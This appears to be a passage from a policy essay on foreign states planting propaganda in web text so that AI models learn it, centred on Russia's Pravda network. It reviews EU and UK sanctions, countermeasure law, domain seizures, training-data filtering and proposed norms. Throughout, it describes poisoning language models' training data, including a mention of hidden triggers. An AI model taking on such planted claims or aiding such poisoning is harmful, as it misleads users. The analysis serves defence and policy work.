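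Neither entry mentions chatbots, crawlers or training data. The Council did address AI the same day, when it listed the Center for Geopolitical Expertise partly over deepfake videos. The decision is therefore a precedent for sanctioning a company that others accuse of grooming AI models, but it doesn't establish that grooming is itself a ground for sanctions. The criterion is broad enough that the Council could probably cite grooming as a ground in a future listing.

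The criterion could also cover the other model cases if Russia were responsible. Someone paid to rewrite Wikipedia for a Russian ministry would be facilitating information manipulation. Hackers who altered a supplier's archive could fall under a separate ground for malicious cyber activities. Operating openly does not prevent a listing, since the same decision listed the state enterprise that transmits Russian television, which had replaced Ukrainian broadcasting in occupied regions. But the regime applies only to Russia, so the Council could not use it against a Chinese PR firm working for Beijing.

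An AI developer in Paris may still train on the Pravda sites, because crawling a free page gives TigerWeb no money and the July decision did not add the company to the separate list of banned broadcasters.

### The Social Design Agency and the British listings

The EU's case against the Social Design Agency is far more detailed than its case against TigerWeb. On 16 November 2026 it listed the agency, 24 of its employees and six media figures under the same regime. According to The Insider (2026), the Council stated that the Russian presidential administration finances and controls the agency's campaigns, and that Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff, must approve major foreign operations. If the Council could prove this in court, it would be strong evidence that Russia directed the operations, and TigerWeb's entry contains no claim nearly as strong.

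The agency had already been under EU sanctions since July 2023 for its part in the war against Ukraine. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026), in *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor*, reports that the new regime has similar practical effects but would also let the EU ban transactions involving servers and network equipment. The accusations include creating "Wikipedia-style platforms". Such platforms could plausibly reach AI models, and the agency's leaked German plan named AI systems as a target, but the reported accusation concerns the platforms, not their effect on any model.

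Britain has sanctioned more people. The UK government's *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare* counts 40 people and organisations sanctioned between October 2024 and early May 2026, and another 56 on 11 May, of whom 49 worked for the Social Design Agency. In July 2026 the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare* (2025) recorded ten more, all affiliates of the Russian media company Rybar. The government's May overview does not mention TigerWeb.

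The legal ground for these British listings is mostly the destabilisation of Ukraine, not interference in Britain. That ground would fit TigerWeb well, since it aimed sites at Ukrainian towns before it built any for Western readers. Britain has also sanctioned suppliers. In November 2025 it listed AEZA, a company that hosted websites for the agency's campaigns.

### Have the sanctions changed anything?

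The Pravda network did not visibly shrink after the listing. The EEAS reports that it increased its output in 2025, publishing about 10,000 articles a day across 101 sites. This is an average for the whole year, so it doesn't separate the months before the listing from those after it. But the American Sunlight Project's estimate from early 2025 also works out at about 10,000 a day. If the network had kept up that rate until mid-July and then halved its output, the yearly average would have been roughly 7,700. Because the two estimates come from different organisations, they can't rule out a small decline, but a collapse seems unlikely.

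Common Crawl's data supports the same conclusion. It collected nearly all of its English Pravda pages in the year to November 2025, which ended four months after the listing.

TigerWeb works from occupied Crimea, and there is no sign that it kept much money in European banks. An asset freeze hurts companies that need euros or Western suppliers, but TigerWeb needs little of either to run software that copies Telegram posts.

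Sanctions have had more effect elsewhere. After Britain sanctioned Euromore and Golos, two supposedly independent news outlets, in December 2025, both stopped their regular operations. By May 2026, Britain had added Euroview and Govorit to its sanctions list as their replacements. The sanctions were of some use, because whoever ran the outlets lost two established brands, but they did not end the operation.

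The Social Design Agency's record under sanctions is also mixed. The EEAS found that its Doppelgänger campaign used fewer imitation domains in 2025 and seemed to have stopped promoting them on Meta's platforms. Either sanctions or platform enforcement could explain these changes. But The Insider's investigations describe operations by the agency in Armenia and Israel in 2026, three years after the EU first listed it.

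Poor record-keeping weakens the listings. The Insider's *Half of the Russians in new EU sanctions package* (2026) found two significant errors in the November 2026 entries for individuals and dozens of entries that lacked identifying details. Shevchenko's entry gives his Russian tax number but no date of birth. A European bank is unlikely to know a customer's Russian tax number, and Yevgeny Shevchenko is not a rare name.

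### What a victim state may lawfully do

A government can sanction a private company without proving that Russia broke international law, because it generally owes foreign companies no access to its banks. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. Other examples are expelling diplomats, refusing visas and ending a cooperation programme, which a government can do for almost any reason.

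Public naming belongs in this group too. When Britain sanctioned the Social Design Agency in October 2024, the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Australia and the EEAS joined in condemning it, according to the UK government's *UK sanctions Putin's interference actors*. Naming can also help developers filter out planted text. VIGINUM published the Pravda network's addresses in February 2024, before Common Crawl had archived more than a few dozen pages from the network's English site. A developer who read the report and tracked the network's later address changes could have filtered out nearly all of that site's archived pages.

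Countermeasures, by contrast, would normally be illegal. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, a state injured by another's breach may suspend its own obligations towards that state to make it stop. For instance, it might withhold rights it owes under a treaty or disable a server abroad. The response must be proportionate and may not involve force or violate basic human rights. Before acting, the injured state must normally call on the other to stop and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights.

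Countermeasures require a prior breach of international law attributable to a state. An intrusion at a data supplier could qualify if the victim state, like France, regards unauthorised entry as a violation of sovereignty, but covert publishing usually would not. France would therefore find it hard to justify a cyber operation against TigerWeb's servers as a countermeasure, even if it could prove that Russia ordered the sites. Britain has more freedom because it doesn't accept that sovereignty is a separate rule. It might argue that disabling the servers needs no justification as long as nobody is coerced.

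Poisoning Russian models in return would be a bad countermeasure. The Articles require a state to choose, as far as possible, measures that let it resume its obligations afterwards. Planted text can stay in a model's weights for years, and the state that planted it cannot remove it.

States also disagree about whether a state that isn't itself injured may take countermeasures in support of one that is. Estonia has said it may, and France has rejected the idea. The disagreement matters for small countries such as Latvia, which may have the most to lose from planted text in a small language and less capacity than its allies to respond alone.

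#### Seizing domains

Domain seizures rely on national law. In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 domains that it linked to Doppelgänger, using money-laundering and trademark law. The trademark argument worked because many of the sites copied real newspapers.

The Pravda network looks easy to seize because nearly all its sites are under one ".com" address, and an American company, Verisign, runs the ".com" registry. A single court order could take about a hundred sites offline. The operators would soon be back under a Russian address, but hardly any other sites would link to it at first. That would matter more to crawlers than to readers, because Common Crawl favours sites that many others link to.

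It is hard to find a law that the network has broken. It doesn't imitate newspapers, so the trademark argument fails. Prosecutors could argue that somebody had paid for the domain in breach of sanctions, but Base's *Tigerweb*, an automated search of public lists, found no match on the main American sanctions list in June 2026. An American listing would make it easier to seize the domain, but a seizure would raise a free-speech problem. It would block everything on the site, including the many articles that are merely slanted, and Americans have a constitutional right to receive foreign propaganda.

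### The EU's deterrence playbook

In its March 2026 threat report, the EEAS tries to combine these tools. Its "deterrence playbook" treats information manipulation as an industry with a supply chain, in which some people provide money, others register domains, and contractors produce the content. The EEAS wants governments to target the parts of that chain on which the rest depends. It proposes four instruments: sanctions, law enforcement, digital regulation and building resilience, which mostly means exposing operations and teaching people to recognise them.

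The same report is inconsistent about whether operators are grooming language models. In her foreword, Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, states as fact that they are. The analysts write only that the Pravda network is "suspected" of it, which fits the evidence better.

The playbook is also poorly suited to grooming. Its aim is to raise operators' costs and reduce their reach until the work is no longer worthwhile, and much of that depends on human audiences. Platforms can delete accounts and cut off advertising money, but an operation that publishes for crawlers needs neither. The EEAS itself found that most of the networks it follows attract little genuine engagement, yet they continue to operate. Losing a host or a domain would set such operators back, but losing followers would not.

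Law enforcement would help more against text planted on other people's sites, because planting it often requires accounts. The EEAS cites Operation SIMCARTEL, in which European police arrested seven people in 2025 and broke up a service behind 49 million fake accounts. Such a service could also supply accounts for forums and comment pages.

The European Democracy Shield, which the European Commission presented in November 2025, is more defensive. The EEAS describes its own role as the "sword" that complements the shield. Besides the protocol for large information operations, the Shield includes a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, where member states can share warnings about manipulation. The centre would be well suited to passing information to AI companies, but participation is voluntary and the centre has no power over anyone's training data.

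### Filtering what models learn from

These measures leave pages in crawl archives. Only the developers can keep those pages out of the next model, and they have several ways to do it.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding listed domains | Everything on known sites | New sites, and copies elsewhere | Accurate articles on the listed sites |
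| Excluding topics | Unknown sites and copies, if they cover those topics | Propaganda about anything else | Independent writing on the same subjects |
| Matching known texts | Copies on any site | Paraphrases and most translations | Fact-checks and news reports that quote at length |
| Labelling the source | Nothing, since the text stays in | Sites that hide who runs them | Very little |

Domain lists are the cheapest way to filter training data. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) suggests a "dynamic exclusion list" of sites attributed to hostile states. The list would need frequent updates because some operators replace their sites quickly. The EEAS counted 453 websites in five networks that Storm-1516 created in 2025. The Pravda network is far easier to block because its sites are grouped under one main domain.

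GDI was thinking of live search, but such a list might work better for training. A developer can apply today's list to a crawl from three years ago, and so can keep a site exposed in 2026 out of a model trained in 2027, even if the site has since closed. The list's main weakness is that it misses text copied to sites that aren't on it. Most of the Chinese state text that Waight and colleagues found was not on known government or news domains.

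Matching the text itself would find many of the copies if someone keeps an archive of the originals. Such an archive is feasible for the Pravda network because it takes most of its material from public Telegram channels and Russian news sites. An outside auditor could check the corpus without seeing all of it by sending the developer digital fingerprints of known articles. The developer would then report how many documents contained them. The public would have to trust the developer's count, unless the auditor could inspect the search.

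#### What TildeOpen's filter may have lost

TildeOpen's developers filtered their Russian data by topic because blacklisting domains had not been enough. Excluding subjects such as war and LGBT people removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

That is about five times the share of state media that Li and colleagues found among Russian-language web pages, although the two figures come from different corpora, and propaganda also appears on blogs and covert sites. Still, much of what the filter removed was probably ordinary writing. Exiled Russian newspapers, many Ukrainians describing the war, and gay Russians writing about their own lives also use Russian, and a topic filter can't distinguish their writing from that of Kremlin media such as RT.

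The developers had good reasons to accept the loss. Their model is meant for European languages, many of them spoken in countries that Russia targets, and it can learn about the war from English, Latvian or Ukrainian text. A small team also can't read millions of documents. The same decision would be much harder to defend for a model that Russian speakers would use to follow the news.

Filtering the training data could even backfire. A model trained on little Russian-language text about the war will rely more on live search when asked about it in Russian, and during Latvia's election such searches often returned hostile-state sources. Unless search also improved, filtering would move the problem from the training data to the search results.

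Keeping the text but labelling its source would avoid some of this. A developer could put each page's web address in front of its text during training, so that the model might learn that RT made a claim rather than learning the claim as fact. GDI takes a similar view of live search, where it does not object to a chatbot citing a sanctioned site if the chatbot makes the source clear and adds context. The label does not help when a site pretends to be a local newspaper, unless the developer already knows that it isn't one.

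### Who decides what counts as propaganda?

GDI's own history shows why shared lists are contentious. It used to rate news sites for advertisers, and in 2022 it named the ten American outlets with the highest "risk" of disinformation, including the *New York Post* and the libertarian magazine *Reason*. Conservatives accused it of trying to bankrupt publications it disagreed with. In December 2025 the US government barred GDI's head, Clare Melford, and four other Europeans from the country, saying they had promoted the censorship of Americans.

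Someone who finds the visa ban absurd may still not want GDI to decide what AI models are trained on. A list limited to sites that investigators have tied to a state would be easier to defend, but it would be short. The EEAS classes 86% of the 3,000 most active channels in its data as "state-aligned", meaning that they behave like part of a network but nobody has attributed them to a state. Many are social media accounts, which a list of websites would leave out anyway. Some may belong to people who simply agree with Russia. A list that included state-aligned channels would catch more propaganda and more lawful opinion, in unknown proportions.

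A developer can leave a site out of its training data, since no publisher has a right to be included. But if officials draw up the list of sites to exclude, the developer may find it hard to refuse. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. An American agency could probably publish its findings about the Pravda sites, but it could not threaten a company that ignored them.

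China already has the kind of rule that worries critics. Under a technical standard published there in 2024, developers should not collect text from a source if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful, a category that includes content "subverting state power". A European exclusion list would use much the same method, but would differ in who draws it up, whether anyone can challenge it and whether developers may ignore it. It would therefore need published criteria, evidence for each entry and a way to appeal, and these safeguards would make it lag behind the operators it is meant to catch.

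The same objection applies more strongly to sanctions, because they affect people's livelihoods. Chay Bowes, an Irish correspondent for RT, is one of the six media figures on the EU's November 2026 list. The EU accuses him of amplifying Storm-1516. The Council can list someone without a criminal trial, and a listed person living in the EU then needs official permission to use frozen money for food or rent. The EEAS answers that sanctions "do not regulate content creation or criminalise speech". That is right about a web contractor such as TigerWeb, but it is a weak answer for a journalist listed largely for what he published.

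### Proposals for new rules

The most modest idea is to make developers disclose more. Under the AI Act, a company that uses Common Crawl need only name the archive in its public summary. Regulators could ask how many documents from each domain remained after filtering, including documents from public archives. Developers usually have this information, because crawl data comes with web addresses attached. Publishing the full list would show propagandists which of their sites had got through the filters. Letting regulators and approved researchers ask about particular domains would be safer, though developers would still worry about copyright claims.

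Through incident sharing, the EEAS could send AI companies the domains and sample texts from each new case of information manipulation. It already records these cases in STIX, one of the standard, software-readable formats that security companies use to exchange data about hacking. In return, the AI companies could report whether they had found the material, which outside investigators can't establish. Copyright is less of an obstacle here, since the companies would only confirm matches with texts that investigators had sent them.

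Neither idea would establish that states should not plant the text. To do that, governments could agree at the UN that training data is part of the supply chain that existing norms already protect. Since this would only clarify those norms, countries that see no need for new ones might not oppose it. It would cover break-ins at data suppliers and perhaps hidden triggers, but not the Pravda network.

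#### A norm against hiding the source

Governments could go further and agree not to conceal their role when they publish text in bulk for AI systems to collect. One advantage of this norm is that nobody would have to decide whether an article was propaganda. RT and the BBC could both publish as much as they liked under their own names. A state that disguised its articles as local news would break the norm even if every article were true.

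But a ban on secrecy would cause its own problems. Western governments sometimes support exiled journalists quietly because open support would endanger them. The CIA secretly paid for Radio Free Europe until the early 1970s, and many people who would condemn the Pravda network think those broadcasts did some good. The words "for AI systems" are also a problem, because they would require proof of a motive that investigators haven't been able to establish even for the Pravda network. Without those words, the norm would cover every covert newspaper.

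Governments also use covert influence themselves. In 2020 Meta removed a network of fake accounts in Africa that it linked to people associated with the French military. That same year, the American military began a secret social media campaign to discredit China's Covid vaccine in the Philippines, as Reuters revealed in 2024. Neither operation is known to have targeted training data, but both would have been hard to defend under a strict rule against hidden sponsorship. These operations, and the American officer's recommendation to poison rivals' military models, help explain why few governments would sincerely support a broad ban.

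#### A treaty

Unlike a voluntary norm, a treaty that bound states not to tamper with training data would make any breach unlawful in itself. The victim state could then take countermeasures without first arguing about coercion or sovereignty, though it would still have to attribute the act.

The best prospect for an international rule is a narrow treaty against breaking into civilian developers and data suppliers, though even that would be difficult. The UN convention against cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025, requires its parties to make illegal access and tampering with data crimes, but it is about prosecuting people and doesn't forbid governments from hacking each other. Inspectors also couldn't easily verify compliance, since a poisoned archive looks much like a clean one. Russia wants a binding agreement that would also cover hostile content, and liberal governments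 are right to refuse it.

#### Doing it without the United States

The United States is now unlikely to sponsor any of this. It disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence and, in April 2025, closed the State Department's office for countering foreign disinformation. In January 2026 it announced its withdrawal from the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, a research and training body in Helsinki. It also opposes new binding rules at the UN. The loss of US support is serious because most of the leading AI companies are American, as is the registry that could disable the Pravda network's main web address.

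The EU can still set conditions for models sold in Europe, and American companies have generally complied rather than leave the market. They don't need the US government's permission to receive a list of suspicious domains from the EU or the French government. But some may hesitate to be seen using one after their government barred the head of an organisation that compiles such lists.
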